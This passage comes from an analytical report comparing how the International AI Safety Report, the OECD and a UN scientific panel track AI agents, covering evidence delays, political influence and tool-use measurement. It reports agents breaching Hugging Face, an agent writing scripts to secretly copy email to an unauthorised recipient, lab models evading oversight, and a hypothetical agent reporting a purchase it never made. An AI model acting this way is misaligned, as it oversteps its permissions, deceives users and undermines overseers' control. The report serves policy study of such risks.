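Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the size of the group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members. With 1,200 agents and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is about 121, so the group carries as much information as about 10 independent agents, and the margin of error grows to about 30 points. If the agents were perfectly correlated, the group would count as a single observation. Even a precise figure would apply only to these models on these tasks.

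OpenAI also argues that its products have better protection. A heading in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, since companies often relax safeguards to test what a model can do. But it is the company's own claim, and detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it. The claim also doesn't cover agents that other firms build from open-weight models and run without OpenAI's guardrails.

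The case is still relevant to deployment because, if the cause lies in training, products trained in the same way could behave similarly when a task is very hard and their permissions are broad. Researchers can check what commercial agents do when they can't finish a task. For example, a shopping agent asked to buy a discontinued filter might say that it couldn't, buy a similar one, or report a purchase that it never made.

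The breach also shows that the share of firms using agents is a poor guide to how many are exposed to them. Hugging Face was harmed by agents it had not bought or installed. A survey could count a firm as a non-user while someone else's agents were inside its systems.

In September, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with a new system for publishing them. According to Hindustan Times, the company disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The panel could use such disclosures for further briefs, but the disclosures, like AIM's counts, depend on how thoroughly companies search their own records.

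The panel is well placed to look beyond one company. It notes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such risks, but presents their methods as options and makes no recommendations.

After its release, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for states to consider a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds, dpa-AFX reports. As described, even that institution would convene governments in response to what AI can do, not how many agents are in use or how freely they act.

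### Guidance from Singapore and tests by safety institutes

The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, continues a research agenda that began with a conference of AI researchers in Singapore in 2025. It devotes about two pages to monitoring the AI ecosystem, in a chapter on societal resilience that also covers incident response and infrastructure for agents. A research agenda can lead funders to pay for better data on deployment, but it doesn't supply the data.

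Its companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles for their design, testing and operation. Several would produce useful records if companies followed them. For the shopping agent, they might work like this:

| Principle | What it could mean in practice | What a tracker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can use one payment card with a low limit, but not the customer's bank account | What agents may do by default |
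| Traceable identity | The shop can tell that an agent is buying, and on whose behalf | How many purchases agents make |
| Auditability | The agent keeps a log of each step | How long it works without human intervention |
| Human oversight | The customer approves unusual purchases | How often people step in |

Traceable identity might help most, because it would let shops and websites count agents without asking the companies that make them. But the principles are only guidance, so companies would have to adopt them, record the results in comparable ways and let someone publish the totals.

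The international network of AI safety institutes, which brings together government bodies that study and test advanced AI, has tested agents jointly. In an exercise published in July 2025, one group of institutes looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another at cybersecurity. Because methods for testing agents were so new, the participants focused more on how to run the tests than on how the models scored.

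This work helps address the lack of standard evaluations for agents, a problem that the Safety Report and the UN panel both raise. If institutes in different countries agree on what counts as a failure, they can compare their results and repeat the same tests to see whether agents are getting safer. But the tests don't measure how many people use an agent.

The institutes could get closer to tracking autonomy if they tested agents as customers receive them. For each product, they could record which actions the default settings allow without approval, then check again after major updates. This would need no usage data from companies, and it would show, for example, whether a company had removed the confirmation screen from its shopping agent without announcing it.

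## How often do these bodies publish, and how old is their evidence?

The International AI Safety Report comes out about once a year, the UN panel plans an annual report, and the OECD publishes papers on agents at irregular intervals. Only AIM adds new material every day. Some of the evidence on agents in these publications was more than a year old when they came out. That delay matters a lot for figures on what agents can do, because those figures rise very quickly. The number of people using AI grows more slowly, so the age of a usage figure often matters less than the method used to count users.

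### Publication dates and evidence

| Publication | Date | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, first edition | 29 January 2025 | Late 2024 |
| Safety Report, first Key Update | 15 October 2025 | At least August 2025 |
| Safety Report, second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Companies' safety frameworks in 2025 |
| Safety Report, second edition | 3 February 2026 | Studies from before December 2025 |
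| OECD, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* | 10 February 2026 | News reports in AIM |
| OECD, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* | 13 February 2026 | A survey from mid-2025 |
| UN panel, *Preliminary Report* | 1 July 2026 | Benchmark results from spring 2026 |
| OECD, *Agentic AI in organisations* | September 2026 | Conversations with practitioners |
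| UN panel, first thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | Investigations from 26 August 2026 |
| OECD, policy brief on its AI surveys | 1 December 2026 (listed date) | Surveys from 2026 |
| AIM | Daily | News events one to four days old |

Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition of the Safety Report to evidence "published before December 2025". This cut-off sets only a minimum age for the evidence, because a study's data can be older than its publication date. A study from November 2025 with data from 2023 would qualify, and so did the index of 67 agents, which ends in December 2024.

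Diplomatic events seem to influence the publication dates more than the research. The second edition came out in the same month as a summit in India, where its findings were to inform the discussions, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UN (2026) released the *Preliminary Report* five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's brief appeared as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly (ABC Color, *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control*, 2026). This timing gives the publications an audience, but new data on agents may come out a few weeks too late for a summit.

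### Why the Safety Report has Key Updates

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published on the day of the first Key Update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why a yearly report wasn't enough. When the first edition came out, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were new, and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October 2025, millions of people used them every day. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. The three also worried that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they misjudge how fast AI is improving.

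The key updates to the International AI Safety Report were meant to give policymakers newer evidence without lowering the report's standards. Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the next full edition (AAP, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*) and described the second update's purpose in similar terms (AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*).

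The Key Updates published some findings earlier than the full report. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The full report gave the same number ten weeks later.

For agents, the main new figure in the October article was the time horizon at 50% success, which rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. Real-world effects were harder to update because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, people need time to work AI into their routines, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data. Their clearest example of these effects was that over half of professional developers on Stack Overflow used AI tools regularly, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

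The Key Updates were unevenly spaced. The first came after eight and a half months, the second 41 days later, and the full report 70 days after that.

No Key Update seems to have come out in 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Second key update* (2025), last updated on 1 June 2026, still describes the November text as the second of two, and there was no sign of a third by early October. The team may still publish one, since on the 2025 schedule it would be due around 20 October 2026.

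The third full edition also seems to have no public release date. The first two came out shortly before AI summits, and the next summit takes place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the third edition follows the same pattern, the gap between editions will be about 16 months instead of 12. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027.

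### Three delays

Researchers need time to study what agents are doing, and an assessment's writers need time to find the study and have others review their text. Readers then have to wait for the next assessment to get anything newer, which adds to the first two delays.

The Safety Report's chart of 67 agents, for example, uses a list that Casper and colleagues ended on 31 December 2024 and published in February 2025, so the delay between event and study was at most two months for the newest agents. The Safety Report published the chart 12 months after the study, when the data were 13 months old. By October 2026 the data were 21 months old and still in the current edition. If the next edition comes out in June 2027 with a newer chart, they will be about 29 months old when they are replaced.

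The report used old index data mainly because of when it was published, not because it was written slowly. Bengio and colleagues give February to July 2025 as the planning phase, so planning began in the month the index came out. The successor index by Staufer and colleagues, with data up to the end of 2025, didn't appear until February 2026. The report and the index were both yearly, and the report came out just too early to use the new index. If the summit had been a few months later, the report could have used data from December 2025 instead of December 2024, a bigger gain than faster writing could have achieved.

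Assessments can also take a long time to include newer data. The OECD's paper on agentic AI came out in February 2026 and used Stack Overflow's survey from mid-2025. About ten weeks after the paper, a smaller second Stack Overflow survey put the share of agent users at 59%, compared with 31% in the earlier one. The OECD has no regular schedule for papers on agents, so the older survey could remain its main source on uptake for some time. The two rounds of the OECD's own surveys of employers and workers were four years apart.

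The UN panel was much faster with its brief on the Hugging Face breach. The attack ended on 13 July, OpenAI and METR published their findings 44 days later, and the panel published its brief 26 days after that. A single event is quicker to cover than a trend because nobody has to survey thousands of people. Hugging Face also helped by disclosing the breach within days, as did OpenAI by letting outside investigators in.

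### How fast a figure goes out of date

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *a* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*). Because *a* is the sum of the delays so far, cutting a month of delay has the same effect at any stage.

The newest evidence in the 2026 Safety Report was about two months old at publication. That evidence would be 14 months old just before a successor published a year later, or 18 months old just before one published in June 2027. The table shows the factor by which a figure would be too low by then.

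| What doubles | Doubling time | After 2 months | After 14 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, at the Safety Report's rate | 7 months | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Time horizon, at the UN panel's fastest rate | 4 months | 1.4 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Time horizon, at METR's rate since 2024 | 89 days | 1.6 | 28 | 71 |
| Share of people who use chatbots | About 19 months | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

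The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The bottom row uses the one-year rise from 18% to 28% in the OECD's web data.

A reader who opens a yearly report halfway between editions would find evidence that is eight months old. A two-hour time horizon in that evidence should have grown to about four and a half hours if it doubles every seven months, or to eight hours if it doubles every four. Just before the next edition, it should be eight hours at the slower rate or almost 23 at the faster one. The figure for chatbot users would still give a rough idea of the current number.

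The formula assumes steady doubling, which has described the time horizon fairly well but doesn't have to hold for deployment. A share of users can't double for long because it can't exceed 100%. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using agents rose from 31% to 59%, and another rise in the same proportion would bring it to 112%.

Deployment also depends on much more than capability. Bengio and colleagues report that software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. In healthcare, systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. Experts disagree about whether such gaps will close quickly. The time horizon could therefore double twice in a year without a hospital starting to use agents.

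Autonomy can change overnight with a software update, so no doubling time can correct an old description of an agent's permissions.

### A check against METR's newer figures

METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* on 29 January, five days before the 2026 Safety Report came out but well after the report's cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the report. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, as corrected in March 2026, was about 12 hours.

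Twelve hours is nearly six times the figure of about two hours in the Safety Report's main text, though Bengio and colleagues give 2.5 hours in a technical supplement. The difference is partly because METR uses a different set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The two-hour figure is probably for GPT-5, since OpenAI released that model in August 2025 and Bengio and colleagues gave "over two hours" for that month in their October article. On METR's new tasks, GPT-5 has a time horizon of just over three and a half hours (214 minutes), so the estimate rose by more than half without any change in the model.

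If the figure describes the best system of August 2025, it was about six months old at publication, rather than the two months the cut-off suggests.

It is fairer to start from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes and project forward six months to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A doubling time of seven months would give a time horizon of about 6.5 hours, four months would give about 10 hours, and 89 days would give almost 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which fits a doubling time between 89 days and four months, so the Safety Report's rate was too slow for this period.

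A single model is weak evidence for a trend, and the two estimates aren't perfectly comparable. In March, METR corrected its estimates for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, but GPT-5's 214 minutes predates that correction. Lowering GPT-5's estimate too would make the growth look even faster, so the mismatch can't explain why growth appears to exceed the seven-month rate.

Seven months was still a reasonable long-run average for the doubling time. METR's January table gives about 196 days, or six and a half months, for the whole period since 2019. But an average over so many years responds slowly when growth speeds up. The rise from 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025 already implied a doubling time of about four and a half months, and the Safety Report's team had published those numbers in October. The UN panel's chart gives a separate rate for recent growth,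 so it is likely to stay accurate for longer.

METR's series has since become harder to use. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test with few very long tasks can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. Until METR has a better test for long tasks, even an assessment updated monthly couldn't give precise time horizons for the most capable agents.

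### Faster publication or more careful review?

These bodies could publish sooner if they spent less time on review, and they have good reason to hurry. The UN said when it released the panel's report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. But a mistake in a report that governments trust can also do damage, and it may go uncorrected until the next edition.

The formula gives a rough idea of how far the evidence falls behind during a month of review. In that month, the true time horizon grows by 10% if it doubles every seven months, or by 19% if it doubles every four. Chatbot use grows by about 4%.

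Review can prevent much larger errors than these. Comparing a result on METR's old tasks with one on its new tasks could exaggerate growth by more than half. Uptake is overstated by about as much when developers who only plan to use agents are counted as current users. An error of that size equals about a year's growth in chatbot use, so a month of checking is well worth it. Speed matters more for the time horizon, where the same error equals less than three months' growth at the faster rate. Assessments should therefore review uptake figures more carefully, even if that delays publication, and update capability figures frequently.

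The Safety Report's team could keep a short web page with the latest time horizons, the date of each measurement and the version of the test, and leave the interpretation to the full report. Someone would have to check a few numbers for each update, but 100 experts wouldn't need to review it. The OECD already combines live data with papers that take longer to produce.

Key Updates also save time by covering only part of what the full report covers, which leaves less to write and review. They still involve outside experts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists four Australian organisations and the country's representative on the advisory panel as contributors to the second Key Update. A Key Update on agent deployment could save time in the same way, if there were enough new data to fill it.

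The UN panel's brief was also narrow, but it came out 26 days after the main investigations, which is very little time to settle why the agents acted as they did. After its release, Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel's work, dpa-AFX reports. Their comments could improve later briefs, but many people will already have read about this one in the news by then.

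News reports can also spread misunderstandings before anyone corrects them. ABC Color makes the same mistake as dpa-AFX about how long the attack on Hugging Face lasted, so the original wording may have been easy to misread. The UN releases some documents as "advance unedited versions", before its editors have finished. This saves time without cutting scientific review, but editors are often the ones who notice unclear sentences.

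## How politically neutral can these assessments be?

Politics affects all three bodies, but governments have more control over who takes part and which subjects are covered than over individual findings. Experts decide the wording of the Safety Report and the UN panel's publications, while some OECD papers need approval from government delegates. The clearest political effects on what these bodies publish about AI agents come from their scope and from how officials present the results.

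Influence can enter at five points:

| Point | Safety Report | OECD | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Member governments | A General Assembly resolution |
| Money and secretariat | Commissioned by the UK, with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila | Members' contributions and outside grants, with OECD staff | UN resources and voluntary donors, with UN staff |
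| Choice of experts | A team of writers under Bengio, with advisers whom governments nominate | OECD staff and expert groups | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Approval of the text | The writers decide | A director or a committee of government delegates, depending on the paper | The panel decides by broad consensus |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Topics that member governments agree on | AI outside the military |

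### Money and staff

The UK has closer ties to the International AI Safety Report than any other country. Its government commissioned the report, according to a press release carried by AAP. Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the report's copyright, and enquiries about it go to a UK government address.

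The AI Security Institute is part of the secretariat, and its tests of AI models are also a source for the assessment. The section on loss of control reproduces one of the institute's charts, which shows how well two models performed on tasks relevant to copying themselves to other computers. An institute that studies dangerous capabilities has some interest in governments taking those capabilities seriously, much as a company that sells agents wants customers to trust them. But the secretariat provides only operational support, and the writers decide what the assessment includes.

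The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on UN staff and donors. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, invites states, companies and foundations to contribute, and says that contributions should be public. In its *Preliminary Report*, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The list includes no AI companies, but it doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether the panel could manage without any one of these donors.

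Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a Chinese commentary, praises the report as balanced but points out that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for most projects of this kind. It argues that this funding should bring shared capacity, transparency and joint ownership, not only input on agendas. One protection against outside influence on the panel's text is that the three people from the United Nations University who help draft and edit it answer to the panel on matters of substance.

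The OECD gets most of its core budget from member governments, but its incident monitor, AIM, also has support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. AIM depends more directly on OpenAI. According to its methodology, the OECD uses OpenAI's models to classify which news stories count as AI incidents, including stories about OpenAI. If the models were slightly more likely to miss incidents involving OpenAI, AIM would undercount them, and nobody could tell from the published list.

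There is no sign of this so far, since AIM has listed the Hugging Face breach several times. The OECD could check by having another company's model classify a few hundred of the same stories. If the two models disagreed no more often about OpenAI than about other developers, the risk would probably be small.

### The United States steps back

The first edition of the Safety Report, from January 2025, named the US Department of Commerce. The second has nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, according to Bengio's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The list of countries includes China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the final report, and said it had commented on earlier versions.

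The reason is unclear, because the Department of Commerce did not respond to questions. The government may have disliked the content or wanted to leave another international project, as it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The first edition came out nine days after Donald Trump took office, so the previous administration had presumably chosen the American nominee. Within weeks, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025).

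American influence remained despite the US government's absence. The writers include researchers from eight US universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 industry reviewers. China's government, by contrast, nominated an adviser, but no major Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the list of reviewers. The review therefore offered fewer chances to catch any mistakes about how Chinese companies deploy agents.

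The US opposed the UN panel more openly. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026, the US requested a recorded vote on appointing its members and lost 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with the US, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a position, so about 61% of the membership voted in favor.

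Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US, objected that the UN had gone well beyond its mandate and expertise by creating the panel. She wanted the UN to focus on core missions such as peace and security, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer adds that she refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent" selection of the panel's members.

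The panel can only publish assessments and may not prescribe policy, so the objection about authority doesn't fit its own powers. The objection fits the wider arrangement better, because the same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings and are to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. Those talks might lead to regulation.

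Some replies to the US were more about governance than science. Digital Watch reports that Spain, which had helped to negotiate the resolution, argued that AI requires governance frameworks no state can build alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. These positions are reasonable, but they would do little to reassure a government that suspected the panel of being a first step towards global rules. The UK addressed that concern more directly, saying that the panel's legitimacy, and the wide use of its reports, would depend on trust in its independence and rigour.

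### Who chose the experts?

The complaint about transparency has some merit. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reports, so about one in 65 succeeded. The resolution required an open call with published criteria but didn't require reviewers to explain why they preferred one candidate to another.

It also set limits that protect against capture by one country or company. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Only the US, China and Germany have two members each. The US members are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer.

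Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution doesn't provide for public access to these disclosures. This matters because some members have worked in the industry the panel assesses. Jian Wang, for example, founded Alibaba Cloud. Industry experience is useful to a panel that writes about agents, but readers could trust the panel more easily if they could see which members had recused themselves from which passages. Ukraine supported the panel as a whole but abstained after raising a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

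The Safety Report has a different problem because its writers and outside reviewers partly come from the same small field. At least five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the text also have staff among the writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. Reviewers are less likely to question assumptions they share with colleagues who wrote the text, even if their comments are excellent. The civil society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

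### Who can change the text?

Governments and companies can comment on the Safety Report but can't insist on changes. The advisers that governments nominate gave "technical feedback only", and Bengio and colleagues used it where they thought it appropriate. If OpenAI objected to a sentence about its agents, for example, the writers could still keep it.

The UN panel's members also had full discretion over their text. They describe the *Preliminary Report* as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Forty people who need to agree will often settle on wording that most of them can accept, and the published text doesn't identify who disagreed about agents or why. The panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreements, so the panel could add short minority statements on disputed points.

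Governments have more influence at the OECD. Some working papers need only a director's authorisation and carry a notice that they don't represent the official views of member countries. Others go to a committee of government delegates, who can ask for changes before approving and releasing the paper. OECD committees usually work by consensus, so one determined government may be able to soften a sentence. The US can take part in this because it is a member, unlike China.

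The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) goes much further. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, in sessions with the scientists, who can refuse changes that contradict the full report. In 2014, governments removed one summary's charts grouping countries' emissions by income, although the information stayed in the full report. The advantage is that a government can't easily disown a summary it approved.

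The IPCC's process would work badly for AI agents. An IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and the time horizon of agents can double in a few months. The IPCC also decides by consensus, so a government that opposed the exercise, as the US opposed the UN panel, could hold up every sentence. Leaving governments out of the drafting makes the AI assessments faster and probably franker, but also easier to ignore.

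### What the bodies leave out

A report's scope can give readers a lopsided picture even if every sentence in it is accurate. The Safety Report acknowledges that it concentrates on risks and mentions benefits mainly in passing. A minister who read only this report would learn how a shopping agent can fail but little about how much time it saves. Reading only the OECD's work on uptake could leave the opposite impression.

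The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military AI. The panel could report on a supermarket chain that let its agents order stock without approval, but not on an army that let its agents order ammunition the same way. Governments created this gap deliberately, and it could become large because armies may give agents considerable freedom in the coming years.

Governments can also influence what the panel studies next. China urged it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". The panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its 2027–28 session, before the current members' terms end in February 2029. A government that disliked a finding about agents could argue for a narrower mandate, though it couldn't delete the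 finding.

There is no evidence yet that this has made the panel timid. The example briefs it listed in July were on subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets, but its first brief was about OpenAI's agents, so it felt free to change its plans.

### One chair for two bodies

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. He has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report's text, but on the panel he is one of 40 members, who elected him co-chair.

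The arrangement has practical advantages. The panel wrote its *Preliminary Report* in the three months after its first meeting, and having a co-chair who had already led two large assessments must have helped. The two bodies can also divide the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report partly to complement the panel, which covers broader social effects.

Agreement between two assessments is weaker evidence that they are right when one follows the other. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, such as whether current safeguards would contain a certain kind of agent, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If the assessments reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is right rises to 94%. If one always follows the other, the chance stays at 80%. If one follows the other in half of cases and is independent in the rest, the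 chance that a shared answer is right is about 86%.

The panel and the Safety Report are probably only partly independent of each other. Only three of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, also have a role at the Safety Report. But the panel uses the Safety Report as a source, for example on how AI capabilities are improving. The panel's reference list includes the Safety Report twice, under different web addresses, so someone counting references would count it as two supporting sources.

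Bengio also has his own position on agents. He is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems that don't act as agents and could serve as a check on those that do. The Safety Report mentions this idea among several research directions, without noting his connection to it in that passage. His interest is intellectual rather than commercial, and it would be odd for a review to exclude a leading researcher's field, but a note about the connection would still help readers.

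Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), a summary of a session at the Delhi summit, reports that in February 2026 he singled out agents that run for long periods, use credentials and interact with each other as a key emerging risk. The attack on Hugging Face five months later involved all three, which counts in favour of his judgement. But someone who has predicted an event may also be quick to see it as confirmation. For future briefs on agents, the panel could ask a member with a different view to lead the review.

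### From "not yet" to "unravelling"

The bodies' language about controlling AI changed sharply during 2026:

| Date | Publication | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February | Safety Report | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though they are improving |
| July | UN panel's *Preliminary Report* | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking" |
| September | UN panel's press release on its brief | "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" |

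New evidence explains much of the difference. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ended before December 2025, knew of models evading oversight only in laboratories, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The attack on Hugging Face in July hit a real company. But the panel's tone was already stronger on 1 July, before the attack, so that can't be the whole explanation.

The definitions of loss of control also differ. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition, which requires only that people can't reliably control the system. The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped it, but it could meet the panel's, at least while it lasted. A reader who compared the two publications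 might therefore think the danger had grown more than it had.

"Unravelling" still seems too strong for an incident whose immediate lesson, by the panel's own account, was about basic cybersecurity. A lapse in basic security is poor evidence that safeguards no longer work. The panel's better argument is that agents may in the future learn to plan around safeguards they understand. That would justify the more defensible claim that today's safeguards may not hold against more capable agents.

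The wording became less precise as it spread. UN News, the UN's own news service, wrote in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) that "current firewalls" were unravelling. Most readers would take that term to mean network security software. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, kept the panel's wording but placed it in a story about growing demands for regulation.

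### Too alarming or too cautious?

Critics who find this kind of work alarmist usually object to its general focus on catastrophe rather than to particular findings. Vance's remark in Paris is an example. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has also dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. On this view, assessments that concentrate on severe risks encourage governments to restrict useful products, including agents that mostly do routine tasks such as ordering filters.

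The UN's presentation of the *Preliminary Report* gives this criticism some support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set out to give a balanced account of risks and opportunities, and the report's executive summary starts with capabilities and useful applications. On the report's official web page, however, the panel describes its "central warning" as the failure of safeguards to keep pace. Ressa said at the launch that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. People who saw only the launch would have expected a gloomier report than the panel wrote.

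Other critics, including Tucker, Dignum and Ericson in their criticism of the panel's brief, think that the assessments are too cautious, especially about companies. The Safety Report's record on agents offers some support for the view that they are too cautious. The doubling time it gave for agents' time horizon proved too long for the months that followed, and its judgement that agents could not operate alone for long looked doubtful by July.

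Two underestimates are weak evidence of a bias towards caution, because an unbiased assessor who was equally likely to err in either direction would be too low both times in one case out of four. But these errors are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Safety Report exaggerates what agents can do. Its team could make such disputes easier to settle by listing its main judgements about agents in each edition, then reporting in the next one which were too high or too low.

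### Is it neutral to recommend nothing?

The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This helps keep governments that disagree about regulation involved. It also makes sense in principle, because AI experts have no special authority to decide how much risk a society should accept.

The objection to neutrality is that recommending nothing favours whatever is already happening. If companies are removing approval steps from their agents, an assessment that describes the trend without suggesting a response leaves the decision with the companies. Writers also choose which options to describe and which trade-offs to mention.

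The two bodies describe the "evidence dilemma" differently. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and that waiting too long can leave society exposed. The UN panel's executive summary uses the term but mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. Neither version recommends a policy, but the panel's makes delay look like the only mistake.

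UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further when he introduced the report. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told governments, "Do not wait." He made clear that he was drawing his own lesson and said he respected the panel's independence. But in a statement quoted by Capital FM, he described the rising cost of waiting as part of the report's message, so many people may mistake his conclusion for the panel's.

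The Safety Report also contains some advice. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers working on loss of control "must prepare" for an uncertain risk. They also raise the question of whether to have rules on AI systems' access and permissions, and say that restrictions may reduce the benefits while broad deployment may increase the risk. Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, said that policymakers should prioritize understanding a "potentially quite wild situation", China Daily reports.

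Assessments could be more useful without choosing a policy if they estimated what each option would achieve. Suppose that a shopping agent buys the wrong thing once in 200 purchases, that a confirmation screen catches 80% of these mistakes, and that each confirmation takes ten seconds. The screen then prevents one mistake in every 250 purchases and takes up about 42 minutes of customers' time. Experts can estimate these numbers and explain how uncertain they are. Whether avoiding one wrong purchase is worth 42 minutes is a political question, and the answer may well be different for a £10 filter and a £2,000 holiday.

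## Would these assessments reveal a shift towards more autonomous products?

The assessments would probably reveal a shift towards more autonomous products late, and only if someone else had measured it first. Researchers have begun to study agents in use, and one developer has released figures on how long its agent works alone. The three bodies have made little use of this work so far, partly because some of it came out just too late for them to use.

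### Counting the tools that agents use

An agent can change things outside itself only through its tools, so counting tools is one way to track what agents do. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A shop that wants agents to buy from it can write a small program called an MCP server, which offers them one or more tools. One tool might look up a price, and another might place an order.

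Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into three kinds:

- Perception tools read data, for example by searching the web.
- Reasoning tools analyse it, as a calculator or a simulation does.
- Action tools change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment.

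Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because developers installed more general tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer. This share, which is available for every month, is the best existing measure of one of the six indicators, tools that act rather than read.

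But a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it, and Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers. The calculation also counts each download once for every tool on the server. If 100 people install a server with two reading tools and another 100 install one with eight action tools, the action share is 80%, although the installations are evenly split. A trend in the share could therefore partly reflect how developers bundle tools.

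Another weakness probably makes the rise look too small. Stein read each server's list of tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so a server that gained a payment tool in mid-2025 counts as having had it from the start.

An agent's tools also reveal little about its autonomy, which, as Stein points out, depends on how someone configures the agent. A shopping agent, for example, needs the same payment tool whether or not it asks the user before paying.

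### How far agents go before a person steps in

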